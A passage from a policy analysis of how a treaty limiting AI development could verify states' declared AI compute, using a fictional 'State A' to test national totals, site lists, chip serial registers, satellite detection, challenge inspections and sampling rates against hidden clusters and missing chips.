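Epoch AI then averages the two halves, giving more weight to the first. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two halves are independent. Some of the same chips probably appear in both, and both depend on what journalists and prosecutors found, so the real uncertainty may be larger. Two earlier estimates were broadly similar. The Center for a New American Security estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than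 it looks, because the second estimate builds on the first and Epoch's resale model also borrows from it.

Epoch's ownership figures exclude smuggled chips, so these must be added to the 1.16 million that Chinese companies hold. China's total would then be 1.82 million at the median, with a range of 1.45 to 2.76 million. Uncertainty about smuggling alone means the total could be 20 percent lower or about 50 percent higher than the median, even though outsiders have studied China's chips more closely than almost any other country's.

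Investigators were able to compare chip imports with a count of installed equipment at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equipment across Megaspeed's data centers and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference of 50,000 chips, which Epoch AI rates at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, is more than half of State A's entire stock. Nobody has proved that these chips went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did. The gap was found because Nvidia knew how many chips it had sold and could also enter the data centers to count them. A rival checking State A's total would normally have neither the sales records nor access to the buildings.

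### Cases 1 and 2

Suppose that a rival nevertheless manages to estimate State A's stock to within 20 percent, which would be good work on the evidence above.

In Case 1, State A declares 200,000 H100-equivalents but has 205,000, because it leaves out a cluster of 5,000. If the rival's central estimate is exactly right, its range runs from 164,000 to 246,000. The declared total is well inside that range, so the estimate wouldn't reveal the undeclared cluster. The declaration would fall below the range only if the true stock exceeded 250,000, so State A could hide up to 50,000 H100-equivalents, or ten clusters of this size. On the training-time assumptions used earlier, that much hardware could reach 10^24 operations, the level the MIRI draft prohibits, in under six hours.

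A national total wouldn't reveal Case 2 either, and the total may even be correct. State A declared 128,000 chips, and 2,560 of them are missing from their sites. If it has sold or scrapped them, the total is about 2 percent too high, which is too small an error for an outsider to notice. If it has moved them to a secret base, it still holds every chip it declared. A national total doesn't include locations, so State A could assemble a hidden cluster from declared chips without making its total wrong.

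A better estimate would leave less room for hiding, but errors of 2 or 3 percent are hard to eliminate even for a state counting its own stock. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*, which reported that the government had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium since 1944 and held 99.5 tonnes in September 1994. The department could attribute about 9 tonnes of the difference to weapons tests, waste, radioactive decay and other known removals. The other 2.8 tonnes was an "inventory difference", meaning that it appeared in the books but not in the physical inventories. The department's explanations included material stuck in pipes and equipment, poor measurements of waste, and recording errors.

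That gap was 2.5 percent of everything the government had acquired, about the same proportion as in Cases 1 and 2. It was enough for 350 nuclear weapons, using the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each. The United States couldn't resolve the gap even with full access to its own sites and records. Chips should be easier to account for, since they can be counted individually and don't leave residue in pipes as nuclear material does. But a state that inherits years of patchy purchasing records from dozens of agencies may start with a similar gap, and a rival could not tell it from cheating.

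### What a total can still do

A total can expose a very large lie. If State A declared 80,000 H100-equivalents and a rival estimated 160,000 to 240,000, State A would have to explain the gap. The breakdown by chip model makes lying harder. State A might understate its total by 40,000 H100-equivalents without being caught, but if it took them all from the newer chips, its declared count of those chips would fall from 48,000 to 32,000. A supplier country with sales records for that model might well notice.

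A national total also provides a figure against which later declarations can be checked. When State A eventually lists its sites, their capacities have to add up to the earlier total, adjusted for purchases and removals. If it understated that total, it must either make every later document consistent with the false figure or admit to it. The US plutonium account was used in this way. A second account, published in 2012, started from the first one's figures, updated them to 2009 and reduced the inventory difference to 2.4 tonnes.

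A low declared total can't easily correct exaggerated fears, because it could be false. A rival that plans for 2.76 million H100-equivalents in China might relax if Beijing declared 1.5 million, but Beijing could declare 1.5 million even if it had 2.76 million, and outside evidence can't yet rule that out. A low total is most reassuring when the fear was never plausible, for example because it assumed more chips than the world's factories could have supplied. Within the range that outsiders already consider possible, a declared total mainly gives them a definite figure to investigate, and even a first figure that one government publishes unilaterally can be useful for that.

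### Keeping the figure current

An accurate total soon becomes misleading. If State A's stock grew as fast as the world's, 2.6-fold a year, its 200,000 H100-equivalents would become 240,000 in about ten weeks, 253,000 in 90 days and 520,000 in a year. The ten-week increase, all from honest purchases, would equal the rival's whole margin of error. State A actually adds about 5,000 a month, so the same increase takes eight months. The MIRI draft requires an update at least every 90 days, which seems about right for a fast-growing state; annual totals would be too infrequent.

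Nine countries declare their civil plutonium holdings each year under guidelines they agreed in 1997: Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They report to the IAEA, which circulates the figures in a series called INFCIRC/549. The countries list plutonium at reprocessing plants separately from plutonium at fuel factories and reactors, and round the amounts to the nearest 100 kilograms. The declarations exclude military stocks, and the IAEA does not audit the figures before circulating them.

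In 2014 the press discovered that Japan had left about 640 kilograms of plutonium out of the reports it submitted in 2012 and 2013. Operators had loaded it as fuel into an idle reactor, and Japanese officials regarded fuel inside a reactor as exempt. A state could similarly claim that stored chips are exempt if the counting rules didn't mention them.

China's lapse was more serious. It reported 40.9 kilograms for the end of 2016 and then stopped reporting, while it was building new plants to extract plutonium from used fuel. The guidelines are voluntary and set no penalty, so the other governments could not compel new reports. An agreement on compute totals would have to settle in advance what happens when a country fails to report. For example, it could give the other parties an automatic right to ask for a site list.

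## Declaring a list of sites

A rival that knows only State A's national total has nowhere in particular to look. A site list gives it eight places to check, and a reason to ask about any AI data center that isn't one of them. State A's list could look like this:

| Site | Coordinates | Operator | H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Power supply | Planned additions in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
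| A1 | 44.12 S, 128.31 W | National computing agency | 100,000 | 109 | Grid | 40,000 |
| A2 | 43.60 S, 127.02 W | Defence ministry | 30,000 | 38 | Grid | None |
| A3 | 45.87 S, 126.44 W | Intelligence service | 30,000 | 29 | Own gas turbines | 20,000 |
| A4 | 42.95 S, 128.90 W | Weather service | 9,000 | 13 | Grid | None |
| A5 | 44.70 S, 127.75 W | Health ministry | 9,000 | 13 | Grid | None |
| A6 | 45.21 S, 129.36 W | Energy laboratory | 9,000 | 10 | Grid | None |
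| A7 | 43.18 S, 126.10 W | Tax authority | 9,000 | 10 | Grid | None |
| A8 | 44.05 S, 128.77 W | Statistics office | 4,000 | 6 | Grid | None |
| Total | | | 200,000 | 227 | | 60,000 |

State A is fictional, so its coordinates are in an empty part of the South Pacific. The power figures are rounded and include cooling. They use the same assumptions as the national total (1.4 kilowatts per H100-class chip and 2.4 per newer chip). A3 needs less power than A2 for the same capacity because all its chips are the newer model.

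Site lists are common in arms control. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the START I treaty came with a classified agreement on exchanging the coordinates and site diagrams of strategic weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

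### What each entry needs

Drafters first have to decide what counts as one site. Epoch AI's public catalogue of AI data centers groups buildings together if they share an owner or operator and are close to each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart. That is too loose for a declaration, because if a rival found an unlisted hall 8 kilometres from A1, State A could answer that the hall had always been part of A1. Each entry should therefore mark the outline of every building and give its capacity.

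The entry should name the main user as well as the operator. Epoch AI often cannot find out who uses a data center, or how much of it they use, because the rental deals are secret.

The building plan helps inspectors make sure that a data center has no hidden space for undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues suggest checks similar to the IAEA's design checks at nuclear facilities. An inspector with a plan can measure the halls and ask what is behind any wall that doesn't match it. The entry should also list the grid connection, the substation and any generators, so that a rival can compare the power supply with the declared capacity.

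The list should include planned expansion because big sites grow so quickly. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had no working chips in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. It nearly doubled in 89 days that year, from about 130,000 H100-equivalents in late September to 250,000 in late December, and had about a million by November 2026. Even a list updated every 90 days could therefore be badly out of date. Plans also slip, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. State A should therefore give a date for each planned addition and correct those dates at every update. A new hall that it had never announced would then look suspicious.

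Outsiders can already fill in many of these fields for large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, with chips owned by Huawei. It lists about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for the computing equipment, and gives the Ascend 910B and 910C as the likely chips. It projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 megawatts in early 2028. The estimates come from satellite images, company disclosures and models of cooling, chip supply and chip efficiency.

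### Checking the listed sites

| Check | Does it test correctness? | Does it test completeness? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Yes, roughly: whether a site exists, is running and is about the right size | Yes, for large sites |
| Grid and power records | Yes, roughly | Yes, for large unexplained loads |
| Permits | Yes, for planned buildings and power | Sometimes, if permits are public |
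| Routine visits | Yes, better than any other check | Only inside the fence |
| Challenge inspections | Rarely | Yes, for the place inspected |

In satellite images, Epoch AI recognises AI data centers by three features in combination: cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and a substation. It then estimates the power from the cooling equipment, since the electricity that chips use ends up as heat:

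> Computing power in megawatts = cooling capacity of each unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other equipment

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these figures. A permit document gave a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

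Most estimates are less accurate than that. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For A1, that means a single good image would be consistent with anything from about 71,000 to 140,000 H100-equivalents, even if the rival knew the mix of chips. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 megawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

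Images are better at showing whether a building is in use. In an image of Horinger from 18 August 2026, Epoch AI saw coloured smears over some of one building's cooling fans, a sign that they were turning, and judged the building operational. A second building was under construction and work on a third had not begun. If China had declared all three as running, the image would have been enough to challenge the entry. Thermal cameras on drones can also help show when a site starts up, but a rival would need permission to fly them over State A.

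Power records provide a second check. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A1 should therefore average between 65 and 87 megawatts. If its meter showed an average of 100 megawatts over a year, State A would probably have understated the site. An average of 70 would fit any capacity from 88 to 117 megawatts, so this check can detect only fairly large lies. The rival would also need the utility's cooperation, or fuel records in the case of A3, which generates its own power.

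Permits are detailed where they exist. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, and Epoch AI uses these permits to learn the number and size of the generators and sometimes the number of planned buildings. Publication of permits varies by country and local authority. A2 and A3 are military and intelligence sites, so State A would probably have to provide their permits itself.

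Routine inspections are the best check on correctness. Inspectors can count racks, check the electrical equipment and compare the rooms with the building plan. Cameras can record activity between visits, and Baker and colleagues note that they are already standard in data centers. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from at least one airport with scheduled international flights. These measures do not help find a site that State A has left off the list.

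### Finding sites that are missing

A rival's chance of finding a site left off the list depends mostly on the site's size. Scher and colleagues give a rough scale in the MIRI draft, and Koopmanschap and Barten examined the physical evidence in July 2026.

| H100-equivalents at one site | MIRI draft | Koopmanschap and Barten, if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | Detectable |
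| 10,000 | Probably easy | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Hard, because the cooling looks like a hospital's |
| 100 or fewer | May be quite difficult | Nothing distinctive outside the building |

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because of its cooling towers. It needs about 2,000 square metres of floor, and only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. But the 10-megawatt limit on satellite detection is based on little test data. Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The largest of those four was 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides almost no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

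The limit is also in megawatts, so the computing power that fits under it grows as chips become more efficient. At today's largest NVIDIA sites, 10 megawatts of computing equipment supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same 10 megawatts would support about 19,000 a year from now, and a rival whose detection had not improved would miss clusters with more computing power.

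The timetable in the MIRI draft assumes that domestic authorities help with the search. Governments would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. That may work for companies, whose government can demand sales records and interview technicians. But Scher and colleagues concede that it may not be enough if a country undermines its own search, and with state compute the government would be searching for its own chips. For military and intelligence compute, it is safer to accept Koopmanschap and Barten's more pessimistic finding that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

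As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its public catalogue covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The rest isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* explains that the catalogue mostly includes sites that opened in 2024 or later and should reach about 100 megawatts when finished, with a lower threshold outside the United States. By the US standard, only A1 would qualify, and only after its expansion.

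At the top end, hiding is hopeless. Epoch AI lists 99 sites with a combined 15,700 megawatts for computing equipment. The five largest are:

| Site | Owner | Computing power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
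| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Colossus 2 alone has seven times State A's entire stock. In early November Epoch AI still had it in second place, at 946 megawatts.

A determined state has more ways to hide smaller sites. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat from chips is hard to mask. They also list ways to defeat it, such as building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. A data center inside a power plant would have no unusual grid connection. Scher and Thiergart add that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so some governments could power a hidden site without using the grid. Some ordinary data centers are also hard to assess from above. According to Epoch AI,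 Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

The search can also use evidence other than images. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the companies that supply data centers, since a cluster needs many specialised components besides chips. Customs records can reveal an unexplained surge in imports, and financial records can reveal a large purchase. Whistleblowers are another source. Wasil and colleagues cite a US programme that pays people who report securities violations 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. In one case, three people shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. A government could still stop its own staff from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews.

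### Challenge inspections

If one country suspects another of hiding AI compute at a place it has not declared, inspectors eventually have to go there, and a challenge inspection lets the first country have them sent. Under the MIRI draft, the concerned country first asks for an explanation. The other country must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and provide the explanation within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the first country can request an inspection through the treaty's Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China.

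Inspecting a building is fairly simple, because anyone who has been inside a data center would recognize the racks and cooling. Choosing which building to inspect is harder. Suppose State A has 300 buildings that each draw a steady load of about 5 megawatts, and inspectors may visit 20 of them each year. If they chose at random, they would have a 7 percent chance of finding a given hidden cluster in the first year. If customs records and a defector had narrowed the candidates to 40 buildings, the chance would be 50 percent.

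Delay could also give State A time to remove the chips. A cluster of 2,000 newer chips fits into 250 standard eight-chip servers, which a few trucks could carry away in much less than five days. The transformers, chillers and empty racks would be harder to remove, and State A would have to explain them. Inspectors should have the right to examine the building's electrical and cooling systems, and satellites should watch the site from the moment the first question is asked.

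Scher and Thiergart say that inspecting data centers could be politically difficult. Hundreds or thousands of data centers are large enough to matter, and some run a government's classified networks. More than 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI in 2024, so most inspections of suspicious buildings would find no AI chips, and even a state with nothing to hide might tire of being inspected.

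### Case 1: the unlisted cluster

State A has left a ninth cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents off its list. Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 6 megawatts was for H100s, and current chips need less. Dividing power by capacity at Colossus 2, Abilene, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta gives 0.81 to 0.88 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent:

> 5,000 × 0.81 to 0.88 kilowatts = 4.0 to 4.4 megawatts, or roughly 5 to 6 with cooling

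Less efficient chips would make the cluster easier to find, so a state that can buy the best chips can hide more computing power in the same building. The Huawei chips at Horinger need about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a cluster equivalent to 5,000 H100s would draw 10.5 megawatts, just above the threshold for reliable satellite detection.

A 5-megawatt cluster is hard to distinguish from ordinary data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. Those figures leave out factories and hospitals with similar loads. A rival that relied on satellites would probably miss the ninth cluster.

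Still, the list is an improvement on a national total. If a defector revealed the cluster, State A could no longer claim that its declared total already included it. An inspector who found 2,000 of the newer chips there would have evidence of a false declaration without counting the chips at the other eight sites. State A could still claim that the chips had arrived after 1 January 2027 or belonged to a private company, so the inspector would also need delivery records and contracts.

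### Case 2: the missing chips

A list without chip counts would almost certainly not reveal that 2,560 chips are no longer at their declared sites. Suppose all of them were H100-class chips from A1, which should have 30,000 of that model and 28,000 newer chips. The site would then hold 97,440 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000. Its buildings and cooling equipment would look the same from above. Its power needs would fall by 3.6 megawatts out of 109, much less than the normal variation in use.

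An inspector walking through A1 might not notice either, since only 320 of its 7,250 servers would be missing. Even an inspector who counted every server would have to identify the models, convert them into H100-equivalents and argue about a shortfall of 2.6 percent, which State A could attribute to rounding.

Adding chip counts by model to each entry would remove that excuse. The inspector would find 27,440 H100-class chips where State A had declared 30,000. The MIRI draft asks for the type and quantity of chips in every cluster, and state agencies should have both in their records. But a full count takes time, and State A could borrow chips from A2 to fill the gaps before a visit. Inspectors could make that harder by visiting both sites on the same day.

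If the missing chips had gone to a hidden site, they would form a cluster of about 3.6 megawatts, even harder to see than the one in Case 1. There would be no hidden site to find if State A had sold or scrapped them.

### Training across many sites

Besides hiding a single cluster, a state could train a model across several sites that are each too small to appear on the list. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on different pieces of data and constantly exchange updates to the model, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites merge their changes only occasionally. This makes training less efficient, but the connections can be much slower.

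A list that covers only large sites is especially vulnerable to this. Suppose a state wants 100,000 H100-equivalents for a secret training run and keeps each site at the reporting line. Suppose also that each site independently has a 2 percent chance each year that someone exposes what it is doing.

| List covers sites above | Unlisted sites needed | Chance that at least one is exposed in a year |
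|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2 | 4 percent |
| 10,000 | 10 | 18 percent |
| 1,000 | 100 | 87 percent |
| 16 | 6,250 | Almost 100 percent |

The evidence that such training works is strongest for a few large sites with fast connections. Google trained its Gemini models across several data centers, and Scher and Thiergart cite public estimates that the largest version used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips. In December 2025, China switched on a network that links 40 cities with about 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that the network achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center, but it is a company blog post and weak evidence for that number. Training is also much easier over a purpose-built network than over the public internet. But a government could build such a network for its own sites, so the claim is relevant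 to state compute.

For thousands of small sites, the evidence is mostly extrapolation. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulator that uses published experiments to predict how well training would work at untested scales. It showed that the original treaty text had a loophole that let someone spread chips across many small sites, each below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and connect them over the internet. In response, MIRI added the memory limit to its definition of a cluster. It estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites.

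The main reply to the distributed threat is that many sites are hard to keep secret. MIRI calculates that an evader would need tens of thousands of them, and that technicians would have to visit each one to set it up and maintain it. Any technician might report the operation, and inspectors at one site might discover its connections to the others, although the operators could disguise their traffic.

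That reply is convincing for tens of thousands of sites, but much less so for ten or twenty. The staff of ten medium-sized military data centers could be small and carefully vetted. The chances of exposure at each site might not be independent either, since one security service would protect them all. If the reporting line were 10,000, a technician at one of these sites might see something illegal in the work, but not in the building itself. A lower line strengthens the reply by forcing a cheat to use more sites and more people, but it also makes the list longer and harder to check. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking the chips themselves, while still monitoring the buildings.

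## Declaring every chip by serial number

State A's register would have 128,000 lines, one for each chip. Four of them might look like this:

| Identifier | Model | Site and position | Linked to | Arrived | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC-0481723 | H100-class | A1, hall 2, rack 14, server 3 | A1 main network | 12 March 2025 | In use |
| HC-0481724 | H100-class | A1, hall 2, rack 14, server 3 | A1 main network | 12 March 2025 | Broken |
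| NX-0019306 | Newer | A3, hall 1, rack 90, server 1 | A3 main network | 4 August 2026 | In use |
| NX-0020118 | Newer | A1, store room | Nothing | 20 December 2026 | In crate |

Most of these columns come from Article V of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft. For every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a state has to give the location, type and quantity of the chips, the network links between them, and a serial number or other unique identifier "where available". The last two columns, arrival date and status, are additions. Without an arrival date, State A could explain any unlisted chip by claiming that it arrived after the count. The status column makes it harder for broken chips to drop off the list unnoticed.

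The words "where available" need tightening. Some old or custom-built chips may have no readable number, but a state could falsely claim the same about any chips it wanted to hide. A stricter text would require the state to assign each of these chips a new number and let inspectors attach it.

### Deadlines, moves and destruction

The MIRI draft allows 120 days for a first register, which should be long enough. If staff need five minutes to find a chip, read its number and record it, counting about 128,000 chips takes 10,700 hours. Fifteen people could do that in 90 eight-hour days, which leaves a month for corrections. A country with 5 million chips would need about 580 people to finish in the same time. Getting access to every building and finding old purchase records would probably take more effort than reading the numbers.

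Between the 90-day updates, the MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer, at home or abroad. The treaty's technical body must approve the transfer first, and inspectors may watch it. If chips are going abroad, the sending and receiving countries agree with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt. In an emergency, a state can move chips immediately and report it as soon as practicable.

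These rules don't fit repairs well. Suppose 5 percent of State A's chips fail each year. That is 6,400 chips, or about 18 a day, and operators can't wait two weeks to replace each one. Drafters could let every site hold a declared stock of spares and swap chips within the site without notice, as long as staff log both serial numbers the same day.

A failed chip stays on the register until the state files a destruction certificate. Staff must destroy it under oversight, using an approved method, and nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission. These rules matter because 6,400 chips fail each year, two and a half times the number missing in Case 2.

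### Building the register

For the first count, every site stops moving chips on the reference date. Staff export an inventory from the server management software, then walk through the halls and check it against the racks. They also have to open the crates in the store rooms, whose contents the software can't detect. Scher and Thiergart propose much the same procedure, followed by visits in which inspectors confirm that a random sample of the chips is present. They rate the feasibility of a chip registry as high and expect it to take less than a year to set up.

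**Tagging.** Inspectors can attach a seal that breaks visibly if someone opens the equipment. One seal across the cover of an eight-chip server covers all eight chips, so State A would need 16,000 seals. For comparison, the IAEA has about 23,000 seals and more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities worldwide, according to the MIRI draft. It would be more practical to seal whole racks, or to put cameras on the doors and seal only the stored chips.

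**Updates.** Staff record each arrival, move, repair and removal with its date. The recipient should confirm every transfer. Otherwise, State A could remove chips from its register by claiming to have sent them to someone who never received them.

In the reconciliation step, the state and the inspectors compare the register with the chipmakers' records. Every chip that a maker delivered to State A should be on the register, on a destruction certificate or on another country's register. This is the only step that can expose a chip that State A never listed anywhere.

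Nuclear safeguards already combine records in a similar way. Under the standard text for comprehensive safeguards agreements that the IAEA published in 1972, the operator of each facility keeps accounts of the nuclear material that enters and leaves. The state divides its nuclear industry into "material balance areas", often a single facility or part of one, and reports to the IAEA on each area. It starts with an initial report on all its material. Afterwards it reports changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred. After each physical stocktaking it sends a balance for the area, with a list of every batch attached. The sum is simple:

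> Opening stock + additions − removals = stock according to the books
>
> Stock according to the books − stock found = material unaccounted for

At a power reactor, a batch can be a single fuel assembly with its own number, and inspectors can count the assemblies and read the numbers. At a plant that handles powder or liquid, they have to weigh and sample the material, so some of it is nearly always unaccounted for. Chips can be counted individually, like fuel assemblies, so none should be unaccounted for. The same agreements also require notice of large exports, normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping, which is close to the MIRI draft's 14 days.

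The facility accounts would be valuable for chips too. A ministry could quickly invent a consistent national register, but it would find it much harder to invent matching purchase orders, delivery notes, repair tickets and software logs at eight sites. Inspectors should therefore have the right to compare the register with these records.

### What a serial number identifies

A data center chip is a package containing one or more pieces of silicon and their memory, soldered to a board. In an eight-chip H100 server, each H100 has its own board. On Nvidia's newer GB200, one board carries two AI chip packages, each with two large pieces of silicon. A single board serial number could therefore stand for one, two or four "chips", depending on the board and on whether the register counts packages or pieces of silicon. The package is probably the best unit for a register, because it can't be split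 into two working chips.

Four kinds of identification are available, and a state that controls the building can attack all of them.

| Method | How an inspector uses it | How a state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Number printed on the board | Opens the server and reads it | Copies the label, or moves the chip to another board |
| Number reported by software | Asks the server for a list | Changes the software to report any number |
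| Secret key stored on the chip | Asks the chip to sign a random number | Extracts the key, or forwards the question to the real chip elsewhere |
| Remote location check | Times the chip's signed reply | Extracts the key and puts it in a device at the declared place |

Printed serial numbers are good enough to organise a count and catch careless mistakes, but they are poor evidence against a government, which can print labels. State A could remove the chips from 320 servers at A1 and leave the servers in their racks, with the right labels on the empty boards. To detect this, an inspector would have to switch on some of the sampled servers and run a calculation that only a working chip could finish in time.

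A key is harder to copy. The manufacturer stores a secret number, the private key, inside the chip and keeps a matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. A recorded answer can't be reused because the random number changes every time. The inspector should first disconnect the server from all networks. Otherwise, a dummy at A1 could forward the number to the real chip at a secret base and return its signature.

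H100s already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that it would withstand the most capable states, which could take a chip apart in a laboratory. They estimated that better-protected chips would take at least two more years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also listed resistance to physical attacks, possibly by states, as an open problem.

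*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviews 20 proposed hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most, such as counters on the chip that measure how much computing it does, are the least mature. Ansari argues that treaty hardware should be required to reveal tampering, not to prevent it completely. That seems right for a register, because a state that knows an inspector will notice a broken seal or a damaged chip has to weigh the risk of exposure, even if it could eventually extract the chip's key.

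### Checking a location from far away

A remote check sends a signal to the chip from a server at a known place and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

> 200 kilometres × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres

The operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away than it is, but cannot make the reply travel faster than physics allows. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore describes the method as harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. It suggests combining the checks with a central chip registry, which would supply the location to check each reply against.

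That precision may be enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but it is little use inside State A, whose eight sites lie within an area about 330 kilometres from north to south and 260 from east to west. If the 2,560 missing chips were at a hidden base 20 kilometres from A1, their replies would look normal. A trusted server inside each site would give tighter limits, but inspectors would need access to install it. Chips on military networks cut off from the internet wouldn't answer outside signals.

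American work on the method concerns smuggling. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the available approaches on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It preferred a central system of timed signals, backed by physical inspections, to video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail in chips. It also warned that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. The checks would mainly give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs.

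CSET recommends that a single body should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, and this applies directly to a treaty register. If each owner keeps its own record, the trail can end at the first owner who stops reporting. Somebody also has to follow up leads, which in the United States would be the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

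The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The options include facility inspections, company statements and timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking.

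The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would require a mechanism within one year of enactment. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the bill's provision for "periodic" inspections, because owners who know the date can move incriminating chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is sound. In mid-November negotiators were still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December.

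Nvidia has acted before the law requires it to. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 data center chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). That is about half a percent of the roughly 20 million chips in the world at the end of 2025. Neither the bill nor the software requirement would cover chips that the US government holds at home, and a rival government would hardly accept an American company's software as evidence.

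### How many chips to check

For the declared chips, inspectors don't need perfect identifiers or a full count. They need a random sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips on the register is missing. One random check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is present. The probability that *n* checks all do so is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so

> chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

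In Case 2, 2,560 of the 128,000 chips are missing, so *f* is 0.02. With 150 checks, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or 95 percent. As a rule of thumb, 95 percent confidence takes about 3 ÷ *f* checks.

| Share missing | Missing chips in State A | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,400 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 2,560 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 1,280 | 299 | 459 |
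| 0.1% | 128 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the register, which is true here. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing, not the length of the register. This favours countries with a lot of chips. If a country with 5 million chips were missing the same 2,560, the share would be 0.05 percent, and inspectors would need about 5,850 checks to have the same chance of noticing. Negotiators should therefore decide how many missing chips would be dangerous and calculate each country's sample from that number, rather than apply one percentage to every country.

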